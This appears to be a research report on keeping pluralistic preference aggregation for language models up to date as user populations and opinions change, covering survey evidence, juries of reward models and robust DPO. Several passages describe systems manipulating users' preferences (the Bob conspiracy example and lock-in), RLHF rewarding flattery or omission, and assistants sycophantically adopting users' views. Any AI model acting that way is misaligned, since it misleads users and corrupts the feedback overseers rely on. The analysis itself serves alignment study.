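A developer with up-to-date shares would make these choices, but a model trained under the average rule when C had 20% keeps giving X. If C's share reaches 40%, users' average score falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and retraining would raise it only to 0.58. Most of the fall happens because none of the three responses suits C as well as X suits A. However, retraining would double the score for members of C, from 0.2 to 0.4.

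The max-min rule uses no weights, so a change in the groups' shares never alters its choice, but a small change of opinion can. Z's lowest score is only 0.1 above Y's, so Y wins if any group, however small, lowers its score for Z below Y's lowest score.

Under the average rule, the same change of opinion matters more when it comes from a larger group. X leads Y by 0.04, so X falls behind if A's score for it drops by more than 0.08, or B's by more than 0.13. If C's score for X dropped to zero, X would only tie with Y.

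The Nash rule can react sharply to small changes in scores near zero. If C's score for Y fell from 0.4 to 0.33, the rule would switch to X, the response that C likes least. C would still prefer Y, but C's proportional gain from Y would no longer outweigh the losses to A and B.

Now suppose a new group, D, arrives and scores X, Y and Z at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. A developer with data on D would switch to Y under the max-min rule however small D was, but under the average rule only once D exceeded 9% of users. Without data on D, a model trained under max-min would keep giving Z, which D scores at 0.2, while the developer would still record a worst-group score of 0.5.

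Each rule is therefore sensitive to a different change. A developer may want to consider max-min if they expect the mix of users to vary, or the average if they expect small groups' opinions to change. Under any of the rules, the top response stays the same if the change is too small to close the gap between it and the second.

### How often people change their answers

People do not always answer the same question the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this by asking which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, expected gain in lifespan and past violent crimes.

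Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that people would be less likely to remember the scenarios. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 people completed all five.

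On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced. Those who weighed more features or took longer to decide also changed their answers more often.

These reversals could have happened even if nobody's preferences changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose scores for two patients always differ by 1.39 will still pick the lower-scoring one 20% of the time. Comparing answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart would show how much of the instability came from this randomness, but Keswani and colleagues combined both in one measure.

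Their second measure comes closer to detecting real change. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions gave the same predictions on new cases, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). Even if someone's priorities never changed, their models would differ somewhat because each was fitted to just 60 choices. But the small samples don't explain why the differences grew with time, so some people's priorities probably did change.

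The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, which left 147 people stable on both, 153 unstable on both, and 104 in between. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The gap was 5 points for a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices, but that model predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

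Much of this gap may reflect how hard inconsistent people are to predict, since the test did not separate earlier answers from later ones. In another test, Keswani and colleagues trained on one session and predicted answers in later sessions. For the unstable group, error rose with the number of questions since training when the training session was 1, 3 or 4. For session 2, the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

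The rise in error was modest. If the regression in the paper's appendix uses natural logarithms, error after training on session 1 rose by about 4 percentage points for the unstable group and about 2 points for the stable group between the 10th and the 240th later question. The five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so the study cannot show whether error would keep rising over months.

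**Revision or noise.** It is harder to decide which changes a developer should follow. Participants who gave steady answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have grown tired, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence and weighting recent choices more heavily would do harm. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better evidence and the extra weight would help.

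The people who were unstable on both measures are just as hard to interpret. They may have answered carelessly, or they may have judged each case on its merits. The importance they gave to each feature shifted a lot, and the total shift correlated with session number at 0.74. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure adds up the shifts from every session so far and so cannot fall. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't distinguish moral revision from noise using choices alone, and need people's reasons as well.

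Random reversals do less damage to a group's score than to a model of one person. If 60% of a group prefer one answer and every member makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, the measured share stays at 56% from month to month. This makes the group look more divided than it is. Its fitted score gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24, which reduces its influence under the average rule. Reversals in the same direction would be more serious for a group's score, but the paper doesn't report whether participants' answers to the repeated scenarios moved in a common direction.

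### How far whole populations move

Repeated surveys are better evidence of changes across a whole group, and some alignment datasets draw directly on them. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. Srewa and colleagues later used it to compare aggregation rules, with each country's answers fixed.

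In the same series, Pew Research Center (2020) reported that the share of Americans who said society should accept homosexuality rose from 49% in 2007 to 72% in 2019. Axios' *How views on homosexuality vary around the world* (2020) highlighted six countries with notable changes.

| Country | 2013 (India: 2014) | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 32% | 54% |
| India | 15% | 37% |
| Turkey | 9% | 25% |
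| United States | 60% | 72% |
| Greece | 53% | 48% |
| Lebanon | 18% | 13% |

In South Africa, acceptance went from a minority view to a majority view within six years, so a majority-vote label would have reversed. The falls in Greece and Lebanon are less certain, because a drop of five points is only a little larger than sampling error if each survey had about 1,000 respondents.

Past stability did not reliably predict future stability. Pew Research Center (2013) described attitudes as fairly stable since 2007 in most countries it surveyed, except South Korea, the United States and Canada. South Africa's figure barely moved between 2002 and 2013, then rose 22 points by 2019. A developer checking the trend in 2013 would have seen little reason to plan for new data there.

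The data from the six countries also illustrate how these changes affect a fixed rule. Suppose a model has to state one percentage for all six, and each country's score is 1 minus the distance between the model's percentage and its own. With equal weights, all percentages from 18% to 32% tie for the best result under the average rule on the older data, so the table uses the midpoint. For the max-min rule, the scores are those of the worst-served country.

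| Rule | Percentage chosen on old data | Score on old data | Score in 2019 | Best possible in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25% | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.835 |
| Max-min | 34.5% | 0.745 | 0.625 | 0.705 |

Failing to update causes a loss of 0.04 under the average rule and 0.08 under max-min. The max-min choice depends only on the highest and lowest countries, so the 22-point rises in South Africa and India do not affect it. The max-min loss comes from the United States, which was already the highest and rose further. This example exaggerates the typical problem, because attitudes to homosexuality have changed unusually fast and Axios chose these countries because their attitudes had changed.

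Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found a less dramatic result with a wider set of questions in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to estimate how people would divide among the options on 75 questions that appeared in three successive waves of the World Values Survey. Both models' estimates matched the latest wave best.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons: the people who supplied the feedback were contemporaries of the latest respondents, and recent opinions are better represented online. Either would tie a model's answers to a particular period, and later opinion could then move away from them as it moved away from the earlier waves. However, the study did not track opinion after the latest wave, and it covers only countries whose answers the models matched about as well as the average of all countries' answers did.

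Scholars disagree about what changing survey answers mean. According to *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), some think people's beliefs are generally stable and attribute fluctuations to short-term changes or measurement error, while others find that social change and life events have lasting effects. Random error is unlikely to explain a national rise of 22 points, because errors in both directions would mostly cancel. But a country's opinion can also shift as young people replace old ones, without any individual changing their mind. If a developer groups people by country, this shift is a change in the country's score, but if the developer groups them by generation, much of it is a change in how much weight each generation has.

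The meaning of a survey question can change even when its wording stays the same, which *AI-Augmented Surveys* treats as a separate problem. Repeating the survey would not reveal this, so a developer should also ask some respondents how they understood the question.

### Preferences that the system itself changes

A system that talks to people can also influence what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model in which a person's scoring of outcomes can change at every step, partly because of what the system does.

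In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores +100. Three exposures total +100, so a system that maximises the sum of these scores, each based on his preferences at the time, will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob would have rejected the conversion beforehand but endorses it afterwards.

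Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent his conversion. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his preferences, the best policy by that standard keeps him one and steers him back if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodic retraining may not fix it, because a person whose views the system has maintained will express the same views when the developer asks again.

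Using original preferences still leaves some reasons to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life. The system has succeeded by his original preferences, even though he is now permanently unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

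| How the objective judges the system | Weakness |
|---|---|
| By the person's preferences at each moment | It can reward changing the person |
| By the person's final preferences | It ignores earlier objections |
| By the person's initial preferences | It can lock them in |
| By the preferences the person would have had without the system | It cannot credit the system for helping someone improve on that course |
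| By current preferences, if they develop as they would have without the system | It may allow little beyond doing nothing |
| By the next step only | Some influence works in one step, as clickbait does |
| By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| By whether every version of the person would prefer the system to no system | Often only inaction qualifies |

They liken ordinary RLHF to judging by final preferences, because annotators rate a response after reading it. Training can then reward a response for persuading the annotator by flattery or by leaving things out. A system that learns reward models once and then optimises over long conversations is closer to judging by initial preferences, which risks locking those preferences in. A fixed aggregation rule built on old scores has the same risk.

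If the developer retrains on feedback from people who have already used the system, the choice of rule also affects which group the system is rewarded most for influencing. In the three-group example, raising A's score for X by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the average, while the same change in C adds only 0.02, so the average rule gives the largest reward for influencing the largest group. Under max-min, persuading C to score X at 0.7 would raise the worst-group score from 0.5 to 0.7 without any improvement in the answers. Max-min is meant to protect C, but it would give the largest reward for changing C's preferences, and the change would count as progress on the developer's usual measure.

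Carroll and colleagues use invented examples rather than human data, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. There is some evidence that this kind of influence happens. In Tessler and colleagues' trials, for example, agreement within groups had risen by the end of a session with an AI mediator.

Everyday assistants may have a subtler effect by agreeing with whatever each user already thinks. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) report a small test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted towards the user's stated view on disputed questions. They distinguish revising an answer for a reason from revising it under pressure. If an assistant gives way to each user's view, high ratings from every group may only mean that each group heard its own opinion repeated, so they are poor evidence that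 the groups have found something they can all accept.

### Evidence from new users and later use

Gârbacea argues that feedback from a few thousand annotators cannot represent billions of users, and that a static reward model cannot follow their changing needs. This is plausible, but Gârbacea does not estimate how much performance is lost, and some direct tests have found only small losses. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were almost as accurate for new annotators as for those whose feedback trained them, and Bakker and colleagues' system kept its advantage over the systems it was compared with on unseen topics. Neither test allowed time for opinions to change, so they provide little evidence about a model that has been in use for years.

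Few studies follow people after they have used a chatbot's advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did so with a browser extension called BITE, which asks for ratings after a conversation on a subject such as travel, shopping or job applications. If BITE later detects a related event, such as an email confirming a booking, it asks whether the person would now rate the conversation differently.

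Eight people used it for two weeks. They had 182 recorded conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. The two sets of ratings differed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they had checked other sources or looked again at their options.

This is weak evidence of a general pattern. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045). The questionnaire covered six qualities, and if the researchers tested each separately, there was about a one-in-four chance that at least one result would fall below 0.05 by luck. The related event doesn't prove that the person followed the chatbot's advice.

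Still, the study identifies a gap in the preference data that developers use to train models, because annotators usually rate a response before anyone has acted on it. The resulting error may differ between groups. If one group relies more than another on a model's medical or financial advice, its members will discover more of the mistakes, and their first ratings will overstate how well the model serves them.

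## Detecting a shift and updating the system

When a model's ratings fall, the cause may be new users, changed opinions, unfamiliar questions or chance, and each calls for a different response. A developer can tell them apart by repeating the same measurements at intervals. The procedure below uses ordinary survey methods, and there is more evidence for its individual steps than for the full procedure.

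### A maintenance procedure

1. Before release, the developer chooses a fixed set of questions, stores the model's responses, and has a sample of each group rate them.
2. At regular intervals, a fresh random sample of each group rates the same stored responses on the same scale. The sample also rates the current model's answers to questions that users have recently asked.
3. A few days later, some of the same people rate the stored responses again, which shows how much answers vary when opinions have had little time to change.
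4. The developer compares each group's change since the first measurement with this ordinary variation, and confirms any large change with a second fresh sample.
5. The developer then chooses a repair that fits the pattern of changes.

The developer has to store the responses because a new version of the model would answer differently, and the developer couldn't tell whether the people or the responses had changed.

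Suppose about half of a group accept a particular response, and 300 people rate it at each check. Even if opinion stays the same, the results of two checks will differ by up to 8 percentage points 95% of the time. With ten groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one will move by more than that through luck. Raising the threshold for detecting a shift to about 11.5 points reduces that chance to 5%. Averaging over many responses also reduces the noise, though by less than the number of ratings suggests, because the same people supply them all.

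The worst-group score is easy to misread because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If ten groups all have a true acceptance rate of 60%, the lowest measured rate will average about 56% with 300 people per group and 52% with 100. A developer who surveys fewer people in the second check to save money could therefore see the worst-group score fall when nothing has changed. The group that came last will also tend to do better next time, because its first result was probably low partly by chance, so a repair that had no effect can look successful.

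Asking the same people the same questions again measures a different kind of noise, which is their own inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues found that people gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time. If everyone does this 20% of the time, the acceptance rate among the same 300 people will typically move by about 3 points between sessions. If one check shows much more inconsistency than usual, the developer should look for a confusing survey or careless respondents before concluding that values have changed.

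A developer needs to survey about 390 people from a group at each check to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in that group. With ten groups and a 15-minute survey at £15 an hour, each check would cost about £15,000. Detecting a 5-point fall would cost four times as much.

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' shares of users have changed, but their ratings have not | A different mix of users | New weights in the rule |
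| Ratings of the stored responses have changed, and refitted reward models predict them well | Changed opinions | Refitted reward models |
| Ratings of the stored responses are steady, but ratings of recent answers have fallen | New kinds of question | New preference data on those questions |
| Refitted reward models still predict some people badly | A missing group, or a concern the models cannot represent | New data, then a new group or a larger model |
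| Predictions are accurate, but people object to how the system balances the groups | Disagreement about the rule | A different rule, after consultation |

Reweighting does nothing under the max-min rule, which has no weights. When a repair involves refitting, the developer should hold back some of the new ratings and check that the refitted models predict them.

### Changing the rule without retraining

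A rule that chooses among finished responses can change from one request to the next, but changing it helps little if the model no longer writes the responses that the new rule would choose. In the earlier example where 70% of the feedback came from people who like detail, the trained model wrote a concise answer only 0.2% of the time, so a set of sixteen drafts would include one about 3% of the time. A developer who expects to change the rule can take drafts from a model fine-tuned only on good examples, as Bakker and colleagues did, or ask for deliberately varied responses, as Zhang and colleagues did.

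### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (APA) is an updating method built around this kind of selection. It keeps the expensive part of the reward model and replaces the people the model represents. Unlike APA, the similarly named APPA adapts its weights only during training.

The reward model is low-rank, meaning that a few shared components account for everyone's scores. Person $n$'s score for response $y$ is

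$$R_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\, v_k(y)$$

where $v_k(y)$ is the response's score on component $k$ and $w_{n,k}$ is the weight that person gives it. Suppose a response scores 2 on one component and −1 on another. Someone with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 gives it 0.8. If that person comes to care more about the second component and the weight rises to 1.2, the score falls to −0.2. Updating the model for this person means changing two numbers. Park and colleagues' personal reward models work in a similar way.

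1. The developer collects comparisons from many people, recording who made each one, and fits the components and everyone's weights together.
2. For each request, a language model drafts varied responses. The reward models of a sample of people, called the jury, each rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, new participants answer some of the original questions. The developer keeps the components fixed, estimates only the newcomers' weights, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

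The third step is cheap because it requires estimating only a few numbers. Freedman cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that ten comparisons can be enough for one person, and uses 20 in her own experiment. If jurors take two minutes per comparison and are paid £15 an hour, 20 comparisons from each of 30 new jurors would cost £300.

As in the Habermas Machine, voting on rankings avoids comparing jurors' incomparable scores but ignores how strongly jurors feel. An auditor can see how each juror ranked the drafts but may struggle to explain why, because learned components have no predefined meanings.

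To test the method on a large change in values, Freedman simulated populations from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person had weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand. Three-quarters of the 16th-century population were traditionalists, the 20th-century population was evenly split between traditionalists and liberals, and 70% of the 21st-century population were progressives. Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers, and separate instances of it rated how far each answer upheld each concern.

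After 20 comparisons, the estimated reward models matched the simulated person's true preference on 86% to 91% of pairs of answers. Freedman then had juries of 30 vote on three questions under four voting rules, repeating each vote with 200 different juries. The table gives the most frequent winner on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. Plurality counts only first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.

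| Jury | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | No, because God put men in charge | Same |
| 20th century | Gradual voting rights, earned by war work | Same |
| 21st century | The same rights, without conditions | Same |
| Ten jurors from each century | No, because God put men in charge | Gradual voting rights, earned by war work |

Across the three questions, the four rules gave the same result in seven of the nine cases with jurors from one century, but in only one of the three with mixed juries, so the choice of rule mattered most when the jury disagreed most. In the mixed jury above, the 16th-century members probably did well under plurality and instant runoff because they agreed with one another far more than the others did, so their first choices fell on fewer answers.

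The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. The mixed jury's winners in the table won only 55% to 67% of the 200 draws, depending on the rule. A developer using juries of 30 could get a different result by drawing another jury from the same population, so repeating the draw is worthwhile before concluding that opinion has changed.

Freedman acknowledges that the winners for single centuries largely follow from the weights she chose. She also used the six moral concerns as components instead of learning components from comparisons, so the experiment does not test whether learned components remain useful as values change.

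**How many past jurors to keep.** An older juror adds to the size of the jury but may hold outdated views. Freedman's answer is a sliding window, which keeps the jurors recruited in the last $\omega$ periods and drops the rest. She proves that

$$\text{jury error} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Each person's weights define a direction, and the jury error is the average distance the jurors' directions would have to move to match the current population. This distance is 2 between opposite directions and 0.17 between directions 10 degrees apart. Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. The last term is staleness, and $\delta$ is the furthest the population moves in one period.

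If the sampling error is 0.30 with one period's jurors, halving it to 0.15 takes about 32 times as many jurors, because with six components the error is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth root of their number. The table leaves out estimation error.

| Periods kept | Sampling error | Staleness if δ = 0.02 | Total | Staleness if δ = 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
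| 4 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Keeping four periods is better than keeping one or twelve when change is slow, but only the newest jurors are worth keeping when it is fast. The developer doesn't know $\delta$ in advance and has to estimate it from past checks. The result also bounds the error in the jury's make-up but not in its decisions, and a small change in a divided jury can change the winner.

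The error bound covers only preferences that the fixed components can represent. Suppose the original comparisons revealed differences of taste in detail and formality, and users later start to care whether an answer discloses its sources. Each juror will give the same score to two equally detailed and formal answers, whatever the weights, even if only one discloses its sources. More comparisons would not fix this. If the new participants answer only old questions, source disclosure may never come up, and the developer would not notice the change.

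Testing the refitted models on held-out recent questions would give some warning of a shift. If the models predict 80% of ordinary choices correctly but only 50% of those that depend on disclosure, and the disclosure choices make up 30% of the total, overall accuracy falls to 71%. The developer then has to collect new comparisons and learn the components again, which APA was meant to avoid.

Freedman did not test for this failure, but one of her results may be an example of it. Under all four voting rules, the simulated 20th-century jury most often chose an answer in favour of having the state try and punish people accused of witchcraft. One likely reason is that the simulation can represent historical change only as different weights on moral concerns, so it cannot represent people ceasing to believe in witches.

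### Training for a range of possible preferences

Refitting can begin only after users have changed. Distributionally robust training tries to prepare for the change by training the model against many possible sets of preferences, and minimising its loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}_\rho(P_0)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

$P_0$ is the distribution of comparisons in the training data, and $\mathcal{U}_\rho(P_0)$ contains every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of it. The developer chooses $\rho$. The policy has parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the DPO loss on comparison $z$.

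The three-group example, in which C starts with 20% of users, shows why that choice matters. Suppose the developer wants the best average score. Let $\rho$ be the largest share of users who might move from one group to another. The worst case for both X and Y is that users move from A to C.

| Assumed range ρ | Response chosen | Average if nothing changes | Average if C grows to 40% | Average if C grows to 70% |
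|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | X | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 0.13 to 0.40 | Y | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Above 0.40 | Z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the range is too narrow, it won't cover the change that happens. If it is too wide, users get worse results every day in exchange for protection against a change that may never come. A very wide range leads to Z, the max-min choice. Widening the range does not help a group that is missing from the list.

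In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) apply this objective without group labels. They measure distance in two ways and derive an approximate training method from each.

**Kullback–Leibler DPO** (KLDPO) covers shifts in how often the existing comparisons appear. In practice it weights each comparison by $e^{(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss, $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss and a smaller $\tau$ covers a wider range of shifts. If two comparisons have losses of 1.3 and 0.3, the first gets 2.7 times the weight of the second at $\tau = 1$ and 7.4 times at $\tau = 0.5$. The method therefore concentrates training on people or cases that the model serves badly, but it cannot prepare the model for a preference that nobody in the data expressed.

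**Wasserstein DPO** (WDPO) is designed for data in which the comparisons themselves have changed slightly. It adds to the DPO loss a penalty equal to $\rho$ times the typical size of the loss's gradient with respect to the comparison. The penalty discourages policies whose loss would rise sharply if a prompt, response or preference were slightly different.

#### What the experiments found

In one test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences for text expressing fear, with a small weight on anger, then evaluated it as the weight moved towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training preferences and got worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust methods stayed fairly stable. In a second test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of qualities such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five measures, three of which were not used in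 training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. A reward model supplied the preferences and the scores, so neither test involved human judgments.

Their figures for larger models come from general benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 55% on an instruction-following test after DPO, 62% after WDPO and 74% after KLDPO. On the same test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62% after DPO and 72–75% after KLDPO. Its mathematics score was higher with KLDPO than with DPO (22–24% against 3%), but its multistep reasoning score was lower (34–36% against 44%). These tests measure ability, so they give little evidence about changing preferences.

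The DPO baseline also looks weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on different data. The model scored 75% on instruction following and 20% on mathematics, close to KLDPO's scores. Much of KLDPO's apparent gain may therefore come from avoiding damage that DPO does not always cause.

Robustness may also require more data. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for WDPO and KLDPO that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times the data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) criticises earlier robust methods for needing too much data and for ignoring differences between people. It proves that its own method matches ordinary DPO's rate in favourable conditions, and reports that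 the same analysis gives that rate for WDPO and KLDPO. The slower rate may therefore be due more to the original proof than to the methods. All these proofs assume that the policy is linear in a fixed set of features, which is not true of large language models.

#### Three kinds of change at once

Jian and Yang's three-level method gives the developer a separate range for each of three changes.

- **The mix of groups.** Training gives more weight to groups with high losses, within a set distance of their shares in the data.
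- **The prompts.** Training alters each prompt's numerical representation slightly, in the direction that raises the loss.
- **The preferences.** Training assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the people who preferred one response might have preferred the other.

With a preference range of $\rho$, training on a single comparison aims for a predicted probability of $1-\rho$ that the person prefers the chosen response. A range of 0.01 gives a target of 99%, and 0.2 gives 80%. At 0.5 or above, the target is 50%, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Ordinary DPO has no preference range and keeps pushing the probability towards 100%.

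Jian and Yang tested the method on short social-media texts, again using fear and anger as the preferences. They trained with 80% of the weight on fear and tested with 80% on anger. They also changed the mix of groups and replaced words in some prompts with synonyms. The table shows how often each model ranked two responses correctly, with average accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it.

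| Model and test | DPO | WDPO | Three-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion, no change | 86.9 / 77.8 | 84.9 / 84.1 | 87.0 / 85.1 |
| Qwen, all three changes | 82.6 / 76.4 | 84.2 / 78.8 | 85.3 / 79.9 |
| Llama, 1 billion, no change | 88.8 / 86.2 | 87.5 / 84.2 | 90.6 / 87.6 |
| Llama, all three changes | 87.4 / 82.6 | 86.7 / 81.2 | 88.3 / 83.2 |

The three-level method had the best result in every row. It beat DPO on two models with 3 billion parameters by about 4 to 5 points on average across the shifted tests. WDPO helped the Qwen model but did worse than DPO on the Llama model. Worst-group accuracy often varied by 1 or 2 points between training runs, so the three-level method's smallest leads are uncertain.

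The preference change was also milder than it sounds, because most test pairs must have had the same winner under both preferences. When only the preference changed, the Llama model trained with ordinary DPO still ranked 86.9% of pairs correctly, down from 88.8%. If fear and anger had favoured opposite responses in every pair, accuracy would have fallen to about 11%. The groups were clusters of similar texts, not groups of people, so the worst-group figures don't show how the method would treat a minority of users.

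Choosing the ranges is difficult because the developer has no data from the future. Jian and Yang chose theirs by accuracy on data that resembled the training data, which favours settings suited to the present. In their sensitivity tests, changing the group range made little difference, increasing the prompt range helped up to a point, and too large a preference range reduced accuracy. A developer with results from several past checks could do better by setting the group range to the largest change in shares seen between checks, plus some margin.

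### Learning the rule from past decisions

People who cannot choose between formulas may still be able to say which outcome they prefer in a particular case. Freedman cites *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, 2024), which studies how to recover a decision-maker's formula from such choices. It considers the power-mean family, which is the isoelastic family written with a different parameter. The data consist of each person's or group's scores for the outcomes, along with either numerical judgments of how good an outcome is for everyone or choices between two outcomes.

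In the three-group example, choosing Y over both X and Z implies an isoelastic $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 7.7. If the same person then considers two equal groups and prefers a response that scores 0.5 with both to one that scores 0.9 and 0.3, their $\alpha$ must be above about 1.3, which rules out the average rule and the Nash rule. Further choices would narrow the range, though people will sometimes make choices that no single value fits.

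A learned formula describes past decisions, which may have been unfair. If officials neglected a group, the formula will reproduce the neglect. It also goes out of date. A developer can reduce both problems by asking a representative panel to decide a few dozen hypothetical cases at each review, fitting $\alpha$ to the panel's decisions, and comparing it with the value in use. A large gap would be a reason to reconsider the rule.

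### Giving each user a different answer

All these repairs still give everyone the same answer. Gârbacea and others would instead have the model learn what each person wants, without pooling preferences. A low-rank reward model makes this practical, because the same weights that represent a person on a jury can be used to choose answers for that person.

Personalisation is less sensitive to changes in the mix of users. In the three-group example, if members of A and B get X and members of C get Z, the average score is 0.76, compared with 0.70 when everyone gets X. If C then grows to 40% of users at A's expense, the personalised average falls to 0.68. The best single response would average 0.58, and only after an update. A personalised system also needs no group weights, and someone whose opinion changes can supply a few new comparisons without waiting for the rest of the group.

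However, it is more sensitive to noise because it relies on each person's few answers instead of a group's average. A new user has no record, and collecting one raises privacy concerns. A system that follows each user's taste may also flatter the user, like the assistants that gave way to users' views in Vishwarupe and colleagues' tests.

The main reply is that some decisions need one answer for everyone. Freedman's examples are AI systems that moderate online communities and help decide who receives donated organs and food. A kidney can go to only one patient, and a forum cannot both remove a post and leave it up for all its members. The same applies when an answer affects people other than the user. For example, a user may want a chatbot to help draft a defamatory message, but the person it defames also has an interest in whether the chatbot helps.

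A developer can use the same reward models for both kinds of decision. The user's own weights could determine the tone of an explanation or the amount of detail, while a jury decides what the system will refuse and how it acts on shared resources. Someone still has to decide which questions belong in which category, and people may disagree about that too.

### Who may authorise an update

Updating a system can shift influence from one group to another, even when the update looks like maintenance. Freedman warns that the choices of jurors, questions and voting rule all affect whose values count, and that without transparency and public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes". Earlier consultations left the final decision with the developer. For example, OpenAI internally reviewed the proposals from its public exercise and rejected some.

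The developer's staff could make updates that follow a published procedure, such as entering new population shares or refitting reward models from a scheduled sample. Changes to the rule, the list of groups or the questions in the fixed set would need approval from people outside the team, after consultation with the groups affected. Before either kind of update, the developer can run the old and new versions on the stored questions and publish which answers change and how each group rates them. Keeping the old version lets the developer reverse a mistake.

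Some limits should not be decided by vote. The juries that favoured punishing witches used a fair voting procedure, but a system that followed their decisions would have helped to persecute innocent people. Developers can list such limits in advance and review them separately, though the list will reflect the views of whoever writes it.

Sampling noise can trigger unnecessary updates. A developer who checks ten groups four times a year, and updates whenever one moves by more than its 95% margin, has an 87% chance of making at least one unnecessary update each year if the checks are independent. A max-min rule is particularly vulnerable because it redirects effort to whichever group happens to score lowest. Requiring a second sample before updating prevents many of these mistakes. Measuring the baseline twice also helps, since an unusually high first result makes later ones look like a fall.

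Organised campaigns can easily skew open feedback channels. Suppose 1,000 users respond to an open poll and 60% accept an answer. If a campaign brings in 200 more people who all reject it, acceptance falls to 50%. If those 200 belong to a population of a million users, a random sample of 300 will probably contain none of them. Developers should therefore base updates on responses from people they have selected, and check that each respondent is a real and separate person.

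Training methods offer some protection against false feedback. Jian and Yang reversed 10% to 40% of the preferences in their training data, choosing either random comparisons or those with the clearest winners. All the methods lost accuracy as the share rose. A method designed for random errors did best against random reversals, while the preference part of the three-level method did best against heavy targeted attacks. But a reversed label looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from someone who has changed their mind, so a system that resists false feedback will also be slower to follow real changes in preference.

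A campaign may also be the only way for a small group to report a problem that random samples miss. The developer can respond by recruiting more members of that group and asking them directly, without counting the campaign's messages as votes. If some of those recruits have never used the system, their answers can help show whether the system has changed its users' views.
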